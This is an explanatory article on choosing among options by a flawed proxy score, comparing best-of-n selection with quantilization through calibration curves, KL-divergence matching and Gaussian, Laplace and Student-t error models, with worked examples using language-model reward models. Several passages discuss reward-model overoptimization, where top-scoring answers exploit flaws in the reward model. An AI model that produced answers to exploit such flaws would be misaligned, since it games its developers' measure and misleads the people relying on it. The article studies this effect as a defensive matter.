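# Argmax or quantilization: how the tail of a proxy's error decides which yields more true value

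## The selection problem and how the two rules are compared

Many decisions involve picking one option from many using a score that only roughly tracks what is wanted. Employers rank applicants by test results, firms rank projects by forecast profit, and developers of language models rank a model's draft answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate each answer. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest score. An alternative rule, quantilization, sets a cut-off near the top of the ranking and picks at random among the options above it, ignoring the differences among their scores. Whether those differences carry useful information depends on how the score errs, and most of all on how often it greatly overstates an option's value.

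Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user will see one. The top answer may have scored highest because it is excellent, or because it has some feature that the reward model overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The developer can show the top answer or draw one at random from the three highest-scoring answers. The question is which rule gives users better answers over many questions.

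### Terms

The *true value* V of an option is what the chooser wants from it but cannot observe when choosing. The *proxy score* U is the number the chooser observes and uses to rank the options. The *error* X is the proxy score minus the true value, so U = V + X. A score is unbiased if each option's error averages zero over repeated measurements.

The simplest version of this model also assumes that X is independent of V, so that good and bad options are equally likely to get a lucky score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay on optimising hard for a flawed measure, uses this version but calls independence a very strong assumption that real cases violate. The method of comparison below does not depend on it.

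The *base distribution* is the distribution candidates are drawn from before any selection. In the running case, it is the distribution of answers the language model would write if asked the question once. *Argmax*, or *best-of-n*, draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score, so n = 1 involves no selection.

A *q-quantilizer* draws an option at random from the top fraction q by proxy score, with odds set by the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper. In its announcement of that paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough. MIRI suggests that one possible base distribution is the actions open to an agent, weighted by how likely a human would be to take them. *How Useful Is Quantilization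 for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the full definition. The cut-off is the lowest score that a draw from the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q. Each option above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, the option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and every option below it gets zero, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A 1-quantilizer is the base distribution itself, and as q shrinks towards zero the rule approaches taking the top-scoring option.

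Choosing at random among the highest-scoring candidates in a fixed pool, such as the top three answers out of 100, approximates a quantilizer. If the cut-off score is known, drawing candidates until one clears it implements the rule exactly and takes 1/q draws on average.

*Selection strength* means how far a rule moves from the base distribution towards high scores. A larger n or a smaller q gives stronger selection.

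An error distribution is *light-tailed* if its upper tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, and *heavy-tailed* if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. The two types differ in how likely a large error is to be even larger. Gaussian tails fall faster than every exponential, and a Gaussian draw at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. With exponential error, the chance of going one unit further is the same wherever one starts. With a heavy-tailed Pareto error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a draw that has passed 4 has a 64% chance of having passed 5, and a draw that has passed 40 has a 95% chance of having passed 41. Student-t and log-normal distributions are also heavy-tailed.

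### Disappointment is a different matter from a bad choice

The best-known result about choosing by noisy scores is the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who always takes the alternative with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. They seem to have coined the phrase, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar paper a year after theirs.

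Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the proof in a line. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because b is at least as valuable as w, and the right one holds because w scores at least as high as b. Which option is truly best does not depend on the measurements, so the error of b averages zero. The winner's error, at the far left, must therefore average zero or more.

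The size of the disappointment depends on the number of alternatives and how much they differ. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because every alternative is worth zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. For the 100 answers in the running case, the same calculation gives about 2.5 standard deviations.

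When the true values differ, the best option wins more often and the expected disappointment shrinks, though less quickly than the article first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, found an error in the simulation behind the published figures. With three alternatives worth −1, 0 and +1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When neighbouring values are two apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The disappointment is also smaller when the options share errors. If every estimate of an oil field's development plans rests on the same guess about the oil in the ground, a wrong guess shifts all the estimates together and gives no plan an undeserved lead.

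This disappointment does not show that taking the top score was a mistake. With three equally good alternatives, the chooser is disappointed by 0.85 on average, but no other rule could have found anything better. With alternatives worth −1, 0 and +1, Smith and Winkler put the probability of picking the best one at 73%. Even if every miss landed on the worst, the choice would average 0.46 in true value, against zero for a random pick. The chooser is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. Picking at random would avoid that disappointment but lose the gain in true value.

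Disappointment is U − V for the winner, the gap between forecast and outcome under a single rule. Argmax and quantilization are compared only on V, the true value each rule yields.

To remedy the disappointment, Smith and Winkler advise the decision maker to combine each estimate with a prior view of what such options are usually worth, and to choose by the result, which is the expected true value given the score. Choosing this way removes the curse, but Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. When all the options come from one base distribution and the chooser knows only their scores, the correction's effect on the choice depends on how expected true value changes with the score. If expected true value rises with the score, the correction lowers the forecast for the winner and leaves the same option on top. If it stops rising at some score and begins to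 fall, the correction changes the ranking, and the best choice is no longer the option with the highest score.

### The calibration curve

The *calibration curve* Q(u) is the average true value of options whose proxy score lies at quantile u of the base distribution. For example, Q(0.5) is the average true value of a median-scoring answer, and Q(0.99) is the average true value of an answer that outscores 99% of what the model would write. Averaging Q over all u from 0 to 1 gives the mean true value of the base distribution, which is what a random pick yields on average.

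Both rules can be written as different ways of averaging this one curve. Under best-of-n, a candidate at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all fall below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n u^(n−1), and the expected true value of the choice is

B(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis of best-of-n on this identity, which they credit to work by Khalaf and colleagues from 2025. The q-quantilizer needs no derivation. It gives equal weight to every quantile in the top fraction q and no weight to the rest, so its yield is the plain average

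T(q) = (1/q) ∫ Q(u) du, taken from u = 1 − q to u = 1.

Gui and colleagues use the same average, less the base mean, as a statistic for checking reward models, under the name "tail excess".

Both formulas use the scores only to rank the options, so doubling every score, or replacing each by its logarithm, changes neither Q nor either yield. The curve can also account for any dependence between error and true value, because it records what high-scoring options are actually worth, whatever the reason. When the chooser faces many questions, the curve to use is the average of the curves for the individual questions.

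The formulas show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a proxy will work under hard selection. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, about half of the weight in B(n) lies above the 99th percentile of scores. A reward model could rank the lower 99% of answers perfectly and fail on the rest, and its average accuracy over all answers would barely reflect the failure.

### When stronger selection pays

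If Q never falls, stronger selection never lowers expected true value under either rule. Adding a candidate to a pool either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with one that scores higher, and a higher score never means a lower expected value. Likewise, shrinking q removes the lowest-ranked candidates from the group the quantilizer draws from, and their expected value is on average no higher than that of the candidates that remain.

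The value of each further step can be stated exactly. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues show that one more candidate changes the yield by

B(n+1) − B(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall of the curve at u. A newcomer matters only if it displaces the current leader, in which case the chooser gains or loses whatever the curve does between the leader's quantile and the newcomer's. The factor u^n (1 − u) is the chance that a given level u lies in that interval, with the leader below it and the newcomer above. It is largest at u = n/(n+1). Whether a 101st answer is worth drawing therefore depends mostly on the slope of the curve around the 99th percentile, and hardly at all on how well the reward model separates poor answers from average ones.

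Tightening the quantilizer's cut-off removes the options at the cut-off, which are worth Q(1 − q). This raises the yield if they are worth less than T(q), the average of the group they belong to, and lowers it if they are worth more.

An invented curve shows what happens when the condition on Q fails. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1, Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, and everything above that is worthless, as if the reward model gave its highest scores only to answers that exploit some flaw in it. A random pick yields 0.49. Best-of-n yields n/(n+1) × 0.99^(n+1), which peaks at 0.81 at n = 9 and n = 10 and falls to 0.36 by n = 100. That is worse than a random pick, because the winner then has a 63% chance of being in the worthless top 1%. As q shrinks, the quantilizer's yield rises to 0.86 at a q of about 14%, where the options at the cut-off are worth exactly the average of the group,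 as the test requires. It then falls, reaching zero at q = 1%.

More generally, if Q rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top, each rule has a best strength short of the maximum, and selecting harder than that loses part of what milder selection gained. The best strength may be no selection at all if the fall starts early enough or goes deep enough. As n grows without limit or q shrinks to zero, both yields converge to the height of the curve at its right end. Argmax and quantilization thus agree at both extremes of strength, so the choice between them matters only at intermediate strengths.

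Gui and colleagues' shape-transfer theorem describes how the yield of best-of-n can change as n increases. The yield has no more turning points than Q, and if it has equally many, its rises and falls come in the same order as Q's. If Q never falls, the yield never falls, and if Q has one peak, the yield has at most one.

The proof uses Descartes' rule of signs: a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. In the formula for B(n+1) − B(n), the gain from one more candidate, the slope of Q takes the place of the coefficients. Substituting t = −ln u turns the integral in that formula into a Laplace transform, a continuous analogue of a polynomial that obeys the same rule. The gain therefore changes sign no more often than the slope of Q does. For large n, it has the same sign as the slope near u = 1.

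The corresponding claim for the quantilizer follows in one step. Whether T(q) rises or falls as the cut-off loosens depends on a running total of the weighted rises and falls of Q, added from the top down. A running total that starts from zero cannot change sign more often than its terms do.

Suppose a developer plots the share of correct answers against n and sees it fall after n = 20. If the plot is accurate, the theorem implies that the reward model's calibration curve must fall somewhere too, so the problem lies in what the high scores mean rather than in taking a maximum. Gui and colleagues prove a version for finite pools in which every turn in a best-of-n curve computed from recorded answers has an exact counterpart in the average values of those same answers listed by rank. When Q has a single peak, the theorem also justifies stopping at the first candidate that fails to raise the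 expected yield, since no later candidate will raise it again. With two or more peaks, this rule can stop too soon.

The shape of Q in a given case depends on the distribution of the error. With independent Gaussian error Q never falls, but with heavy-tailed error and a bounded true value it eventually falls back to the base mean.

### Comparing the rules at equal strength

Comparing best-of-100 with a 50% quantilizer would show little, because best-of-100 selects far harder. A fair comparison needs a common measure of selection strength, and the usual one is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* of the distribution of chosen options from the base distribution. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability under the rule to its base probability, averaged over the rule's own choices and measured in nats. A rule that leaves the base distribution unchanged has a KL divergence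 of zero.

For the quantilizer every option above the cut-off has become 1/q times as likely, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and the divergence is ln(1/q). For best-of-n with continuous scores, where ties do not occur, an option at quantile u has become n u^(n−1) times as likely. The average of the logarithm is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u for the winner, and that last average is −1/n. The divergence comes to

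ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Setting ln(1/q) equal to this value gives a q of about 2.7%. For large n, the matching q is close to e/n.

| Candidates n | KL divergence (nats) | Matching q | Largest gain in probability for any option, best-of-n | The same, matching quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 1.40 | 25% | 10 times | 4.1 times |
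| 100 | 3.62 | 2.7% | 100 times | 37 times |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% | 1,000 times | 368 times |

The last two columns show how rules of equal strength still differ. Best-of-n puts most of its probability near the very top of the ranking and leaves a little for lower-ranked options, while the quantilizer spreads its probability evenly above a sharp cutoff. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, compared with 37% for the matching quantilizer. The quantilizer never picks from below the top 2.7%, but best-of-100 does about one time in fifteen, when none of its hundred candidates scores that high.

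Which pattern is better again depends on Q. If Q(u) = u, best-of-100 yields 0.990 and the matching quantilizer yields 0.987, a small win for argmax. On the invented curve whose top 1% is worthless, best-of-100 yields 0.36 and the quantilizer yields 0.62. The quantilizer can also win at equal divergence when the curve never falls. If every option in the top 2.7% is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0, the quantilizer yields 1 and best-of-100 yields 0.93.

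That last result is consistent with the claim that stronger selection never hurts on such a curve. The claim compares different strengths of one rule, while the result compares two rules at the same strength and assumes that the chooser knows where the cut-off lies. A developer who has 100 answers and doesn't know the cut-off does best on any never-falling curve by showing the top-scored one, because each place further down the ranking is worth the same or less.

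Besides being convenient, KL divergence is the measure developers commonly use to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point when they train it against a reward model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* reports that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to the result of such training under a suitable rescaling of the reward, and that this rescaling gives the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. Win rate is the share of cases in which the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the base model. The example with Q(u) = u is the special case in which true value equals the chance of outscoring a random draw, which is why argmax came out ahead.

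KL divergence does not measure how many draws a rule needs. Best-of-100 always takes 100 draws, while a quantilizer with q = 2.7% that knows its cut-off needs about 37 on average. KL divergence alone also does not bound the harm a bad option can do. The quantilizer's worst-case guarantee comes from its cap of 1/q on the factor by which any option's probability can rise.

The formula for best-of-n is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, though much of the literature quotes it as an equality. The difference matters when the base distribution has few distinct outputs. If a model gives its top-scoring answer to a question 10% of the time, best-of-100 will almost always return that answer, and the true divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The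 quantilizer's ln(1/q) is likewise an upper bound when a single answer carries much of the probability. Both formulas are close to exact for long texts, where the same answer hardly ever comes up twice and ties in the score are rare.

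## Why argmax still wins under Gaussian error

If the error is Gaussian and independent of the true value, expected true value rises with the proxy score over the whole range of scores. Larger errors reduce the expected gain from selecting high scorers but never turn it into a loss. The top-scoring candidate in a pool therefore has the highest expected true value, and picking at random among the top scorers, as quantilization does, yields less on average.

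### The regression line

Let V and X be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations σV and σX. A random pick then yields zero on average, so every yield below is also the gain over picking at random. Let s be a particular score.

The derivation splits V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder. Set

b = σV² / (σV² + σX²)

and consider V − bU. The covariance of V with U is σV², because X contributes nothing to it, and the variance of U is σV² + σX². The covariance of the remainder with U is therefore σV² − b(σV² + σX²), which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so knowing the score does not change the remainder's average, which is zero. This leaves

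E[V | U = s] = s · σV² / (σV² + σX²).

The slope b is always between 0 and 1. If the error and true value have equal variance, each extra point of score adds half a point of true value. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of true value, each extra point adds a tenth of a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for arbitrary means and show that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of Gaussian. They describe selection as divided between true value and error in proportion to their variances.

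As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains, Gaussian tails fall so fast that an extreme true value or an extreme error is disproportionately improbable, so a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large positive error. If both standard deviations are 1, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a true value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 4.

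*Embedded Agency* (2019) classifies this shrinkage as "regressional Goodhart", the loss that follows from any imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. It describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction multiplies every score by the same b, so the ranking doesn't change.

### The two rules in numbers

The score has standard deviation σU = √(σV² + σX²). If a rule's choices score z standard deviations above the mean on average, their average true value is z · σV²/σU. The rule affects z but not the factor σV²/σU, which depends on the noise.

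For the q-quantilizer, z is the mean of a standard Gaussian above the quantilizer's cut-off, which equals the density at the cut-off divided by q. For best-of-n, z is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for this expected maximum, which is 2.51 for n = 100. The table compares two levels of error, with σV set to one.

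| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations of U | True value if σX = 1 | True value if σX = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Random pick from the top three of 100 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, top 2.7% | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.84 |

In the noisier case, the winner of best-of-100 scores 7.9 on average but is worth only 0.79, so its score overstates its value tenfold. Picking the best of just three candidates using error-free scores would do slightly better, averaging 0.85. Even so, best-of-100 beats a random pick from the top 10% by the same proportion as with the smaller error, because noise multiplies every entry in a column by the same factor and so cannot change the order of the rules. A developer who picks at random from the top three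 of 100 answers, hoping to avoid an overrated winner, loses 12% of the gain from best-of-100 at any noise level.

The 2.7% quantilizer matches best-of-100 in KL divergence, at 3.6 nats. Its selections average 2.31 standard deviations above the mean score, against 2.51 for best-of-100, so it gains 92% as much true value. The gap narrows as selection gets stronger, with the matching quantilizer getting 83% of the gain of best-of-10 and 95% of the gain of best-of-1,000. Argmax does better because it puts more weight on the very top of the ranking, where Gaussian scores are widely spaced and each extra unit of score still adds b to the expected value.

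The top-1% quantilizer in the last row does better than best-of-100 because it selects harder, at 4.6 nats, and assumes that the chooser knows the cut-off. Neither reason involves a fault in high scores. A chooser who draws answers until one clears the 1% cut-off also needs 100 draws on average, so the extra value requires no extra sampling. But the first answer to clear the cut-off is the highest-scoring one drawn so far, so this chooser is also taking the top score, from a pool of varying size. The chooser gains by stopping early after a lucky draw and continuing after poor ones.

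Returns diminish quickly under either rule. Best-of-4 delivers 41% of the gain of best-of-100, and in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* even best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds 0.52 in true value when σX = 1 and 0.23 when σX = 3. Doubling the gain of best-of-100 would take about two million candidates. Under Gaussian error, the reason to stop is therefore that drawing and scoring another candidate takes resources.

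### Why a fading correlation does no harm

The proxy looks much worse when checked only among high-scoring options. With σV = σX = 1, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 over all options, 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that under Gaussian error this correlation tends to zero as the top fraction q shrinks, roughly as 1/√(log(1/q)). They call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law because the decline is so slow.

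The correlation declines within a narrow top group because the scores there lie close together, while the spread of true value at any given score stays the same, so the scores account for less of the variation. High scores still carry information because the slope b is unchanged. An option scoring one point higher is worth half a point more on average, both in the top 1% and in the middle of the ranking. The calibration curve therefore keeps rising even where the correlation is low.

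### Error with a log-concave density

For Q to be a straight line, both the true values and the error must be Gaussian, but much weaker conditions ensure that Q never falls. A density is *log-concave* if its logarithm is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Gaussian, logistic, uniform and exponential densities are all log-concave. If the error is independent of V and has a log-concave density, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true values.

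In their version of the argument, Gui and colleagues consider what happens when the score rises slightly. Let p be the density of the error, and let r(t) = −(ln p)′(t) be the rate at which ln p falls at t. Log-concavity means that r never decreases as t grows.

An option with score s and true value v must have an error of s − v. Among options with score s, those worth v therefore appear in proportion to their base frequency times p(s − v). When the score rises by a small amount ds, that weight changes by the factor 1 − r(s − v) ds. More valuable options need less error to reach the score, so their r is no larger and their weight shrinks least. The mix at the new score leans towards valuable options, or at worst stays the same. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, the change in the average is

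d/ds E[V | U = s] = −Cov(V, r(s − V) | U = s).

The covariance cannot be positive, because r(s − V) never rises with V. The slope of the curve is therefore zero or more.

For Gaussian error, r(t) = t/σX², so the slope is the variance of V among options with score s, divided by σX². It is positive whenever the true value is still uncertain given the score. When V is Gaussian, the slope equals b. If answers are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), each extra point of score adds 1/σX² to the log-odds that an answer is right. Suppose half of all answers are right and σX = 1. Then an answer scoring 0.5 is right 50% of the time, one scoring 2.5 is right 88% of the time, and one scoring 3.5 is right 95% of the time.

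Gui and colleagues state the identity for true values in a bounded range, but the monotonicity holds without that restriction. A density is log-concave exactly when its shifted copies have monotone likelihood ratios, meaning that the higher the observation, the more it favours the larger of two candidate values over the smaller. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) concludes that when a signal's noise is independent and log-concave, higher signals shift belief towards higher values whatever the prior. A proposition in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) extends this from the average to every percentile, so the median and the fifth percentile of true value are both at least as high among options with a higher score as among those with a lower score.

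Log-concavity is also the weakest condition on the error that keeps the calibration curve from falling under every prior. Gui and colleagues prove that if an independent error in their class of smooth positive densities is not log-concave, the curve falls somewhere for some prior with only two possible true values. Even an error with very light tails can fail the condition. Suppose V and the usual error are standard Gaussians, but one answer in a hundred has a feature that adds 10 points to its error, regardless of how good the answer is. Answers scoring near 4 are then ordinary ones with a true value of about 2, while those scoring near 10 are almost all overrated and have an average true value of zero. Best-of-25 yields a true value of about 1.09 and best-of-200 only 0.59, because a pool of 200 usually contains an overrated answer. Best-of-1,000 recovers to about 1.06, because a pool that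 size contains around ten overrated answers and the highest-scoring of them tends to be good.

### What happens as selection grows without limit

The recovery in that example is an instance of a general theorem about the far end of the curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove it as their Theorem 6. The conditions are that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that

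P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as the threshold t rises.

The condition on the error is slightly stronger than requiring its tail to fall faster than every exponential, because it also rules out tails that fall in large, widely separated jumps. Gaussian error satisfies it easily. For a standard Gaussian, the ratio is below 1% at t = 4 and about one in 40,000 at t = 10. Laplace error has an exactly exponential tail, so its ratio stays constant and it fails the condition. Under Laplace error, the gain levels off.

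The proof compares mediocre options with good ones. Fix any level c, however high. An option worth less than c can clear the threshold only if its error exceeds t − c. An option worth more than c + 1 clears it whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1, which is one unit less. Among the options above the threshold, the ratio of the first group to the second is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

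The first factor tends to zero by assumption, and the second is a fixed number, finite because V has no upper bound. The share of selected options worth less than c therefore tends to zero. Their low values can't offset this shrinking share, because selecting above a threshold favours the better options within that group too. The average therefore exceeds c once t is high enough. Since c was arbitrary, the average grows without bound as t rises.

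Selecting at random above a threshold is quantilization, so the theorem as stated concerns the quantilizer as q shrinks to zero. It also applies to argmax because, given the runner-up's score, the winner of a best-of-n draw is a random draw from all the options that would outscore the runner-up. Best-of-n is in effect a quantilizer with the runner-up's score as its threshold, and that threshold rises without limit as n grows. The occasional pool with a weak runner-up does little damage because, with independent error, options above any threshold are on average at least as good as a random pick.

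If the error is log-concave, more selection never lowers the average V, though the average may plateau. Theorem 6 rules out a plateau but allows a dip along the way, as with the overrated answers. Both results apply to Gaussian error, so the average neither dips nor plateaus. If V does have a maximum, as when it is the chance that an answer is correct, the average rises towards that maximum.

Kwa and colleagues also ran a simulation, averaging 100 trials at each pool size from one candidate to 65,536. With Gaussian error, the winner's true value kept rising as the pool grew, whether true values were Gaussian or heavy-tailed. This checks the theory only under favorable conditions, because the true value V had twice the standard deviation of the error.

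### Limits of the result

These results all concern average true value, and a good average can include many poor choices. With σX = 3, the winner of best-of-100 is worse than a typical random pick about one time in five, compared with about one time in a hundred when σX = 1. Lowering the cut-off does not reduce that risk in this model, because options with lower scores are worse at every percentile. The quantilizer's appeal is that it limits harms the model leaves out. Its cap on probabilities keeps the expected harm to at most 1/q times the base distribution's, wherever the harm lies. *When to use quantilization* points out that a rule concentrating on a single option has no such protection, since all the hidden harm might be in that option.

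The results also require the error to be independent of true value, so its spread must be the same for good and bad options. If the error varies more for bad options, they can dominate the top of the ranking even though each option's error is Gaussian and averages zero.

Gao and colleagues found direct evidence that real proxies can break these assumptions. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true value, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection grew stronger, the large model's rating of the selected answers first rose and then fell. Independent Gaussian error cannot produce that fall, so they concluded that either the error had a different distribution or something else had gone wrong. They mainly suspected that strong selection had moved the answers outside the range on which the smaller models were trained.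 Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two open reward models broadly consistent with light tails. They attribute the fall to dependence between error and true value, but allow that the reward models in the earlier experiment may have had heavy-tailed error.

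## Why stronger selection fails under heavy-tailed error

When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, mild selection on the proxy can still raise the average true value, but selection past some strength loses that gain. In the limit, the selected options are worth no more on average than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The common heavy-tailed errors all produce it when the true value is bounded. They can also produce it when the true value has no upper limit, if very high true values are rare enough compared with very large errors. A quantilizer with a very small q has the same problem, because it picks from the same extreme scores as argmax.

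### An example with an exact solution

Suppose each answer is equally likely to be good (V = 1) or bad (V = −1), so a random pick has an average value of zero. The error follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose density at x is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)². The distribution is bell-shaped, but its tail falls only as a power law, and for large x the chance of exceeding x is roughly 1.1/x³.

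A good answer that scores u has an error of u − 1, and a bad one has an error of u + 1. The odds that an answer scoring u is good are therefore

[(3 + (u + 1)²) / (3 + (u − 1)²)]² to 1.

At u = 2, where the curve peaks, the odds are 9 to 1, so answers with that score have an average true value of 0.8. At u = 10, the odds have dropped to 2.2 to 1 and the average to 0.37. At u = 100, the odds are 1.08 to 1 and the average is 0.04.

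Laplace and Gaussian errors make useful comparisons. Under Laplace error of scale 1, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), the average true value at score u is tanh u up to u = 1, then stays at tanh 1, or about 0.76. Under Gaussian error with a standard deviation of √3, the same as that of the Student-t error, the average is tanh(u/3) and rises towards 1. The table gives a quantilizer's yield in each case.

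| Quantilizer | Student-t error | Laplace error | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Top 18% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Top 4% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Under Student-t error, yield peaks at a q of about 21% but is nearly flat from 18% to 25%. The Student-t and Gaussian proxies both have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, so correlation does not distinguish them. The Student-t proxy is better under mild selection, because more of its errors are small, and worse only under strong selection.

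Under Student-t error, the true value from argmax over n candidates (best-of-n) also peaks, at about 0.73 with around ten candidates, then falls to 0.56 with 100 and 0.32 with 1,000. Quantilizers with the same KL divergence yield 0.76, 0.62 and 0.37, so at equal strength the quantilizer does better, the reverse of the Gaussian result. But strength matters more than the selection rule, since best-of-10 yields much more true value than the 1% quantilizer.

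For the developer with 100 answers, showing the top answer yields 0.56, while picking at random yields 0.64 from the top three and 0.76 from the top twenty.

### Why an extreme score stops being informative

A good answer scores 10 if its error is 9, and a bad one scores 10 if its error is 11. A score of 10 therefore favours the good answer only as much as an error of 9 is more likely than an error of 11. Under the Gaussian error it is almost 800 times as likely. Under the Laplace error it is 7.4 times as likely, and that ratio is the same for every score above 1. Under the Student-t error it is 2.2 times as likely, and at a score of 100, where the errors are 99 and 101, the ratio is only 1.08. A score of 100 almost certainly comes from one enormous error, which a bad answer is nearly as likely to receive as a good one.

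The rate r(t), at which the logarithm of the error density falls at t, makes this precise. Gui and colleagues show that when V takes two values, observing the score s changes the log-odds of the higher value by the area under r between the two errors that could explain s. In the example this is the area from u − 1 to u + 1. For the Student-t error,

r(t) = 4t / (3 + t²),

which rises until t = √3, or about 1.7, and then declines towards zero. The calibration curve rises as long as r(u + 1) exceeds r(u − 1), and falls once it is smaller. At u = 2 the two rates are r(3) and r(1), which both equal 1, so the curve peaks there.

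For Gaussian error, r(t) is a straight line, so r(u + 1) exceeds r(u − 1) by the same amount at every score. With the example's Gaussian error, each extra point of score nearly doubles the odds that an answer is good, however high the score already is. With a heavy tail, each extra point eventually lowers those odds, because the larger error that a bad answer needs to reach the same score becomes more likely relative to the smaller error that a good answer needs.

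### Three possible limits when true value is bounded

The same reasoning covers any bounded true value that is independent of the error. Gui and colleagues call the result a hazard trichotomy, after their name for r, the "hazard slope". Suppose the error density is positive everywhere and r(t) approaches some limit λ as t grows. Then, as the score s grows without limit, E[V | U = s] approaches

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

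which is the average true value after weighting each option by e^(λV). The proof compares how likely the error density makes a score of s for an option worth v and for an option worth zero. The ratio is the exponential of the area under r between s − v and s. When V is bounded, that interval has limited width, and far out in the tail r is almost constant across it, so the ratio approaches e^(λv).

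If λ is infinite, the highest values take all the weight and the average approaches the top of V's range, provided V comes arbitrarily close to its maximum with positive probability. λ is infinite for Gaussian error and for any error whose density falls as exp(−|t|^β) with β above 1. If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace and logistic errors, the average settles between the base average and the maximum. When V is ±1, the formula reduces to tanh λ, which gives the plateau of 0.76 in the example. If λ is zero, as for Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, every option gets equal weight and the average returns to the base average.

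The same three limits apply to best-of-n as n grows and to the quantilizer as q shrinks, because both yields converge to the right end of the calibration curve. If λ is zero and some pool size yields more true value than a random pick, the best n is finite.

Gui and colleagues checked the theory on simulated candidates. They drew V uniformly from −√3 to √3 (standard deviation 1) and scaled each error distribution to produce six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination of error distribution and correlation, they simulated 20,000 pools of 512 candidates. They counted a downturn only when the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 was entirely above zero, after widening the interval to allow for the search over pool sizes.

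The yield began to fall as n increased at all six correlations when the error was Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. It never fell with Gaussian or Laplace error, though with Laplace error it mostly levelled off. Results for Student-t error with 10 degrees of freedom were mostly inconclusive, and with 30 degrees of freedom the yield was still rising at n = 512.

The last result is consistent with the theory, because Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom also returns the average true value to the base average, but at a much larger n. With ν degrees of freedom, the winner's score grows roughly as n^(1/ν), and at a high score s the average true value exceeds the base average by about (ν + 1)Var(V)/s. The gain therefore eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In the ±1 example, where ν = 3, the average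 true value at a high score s is about 4/s, and when n is large, halving the gain takes about eight times as many candidates.

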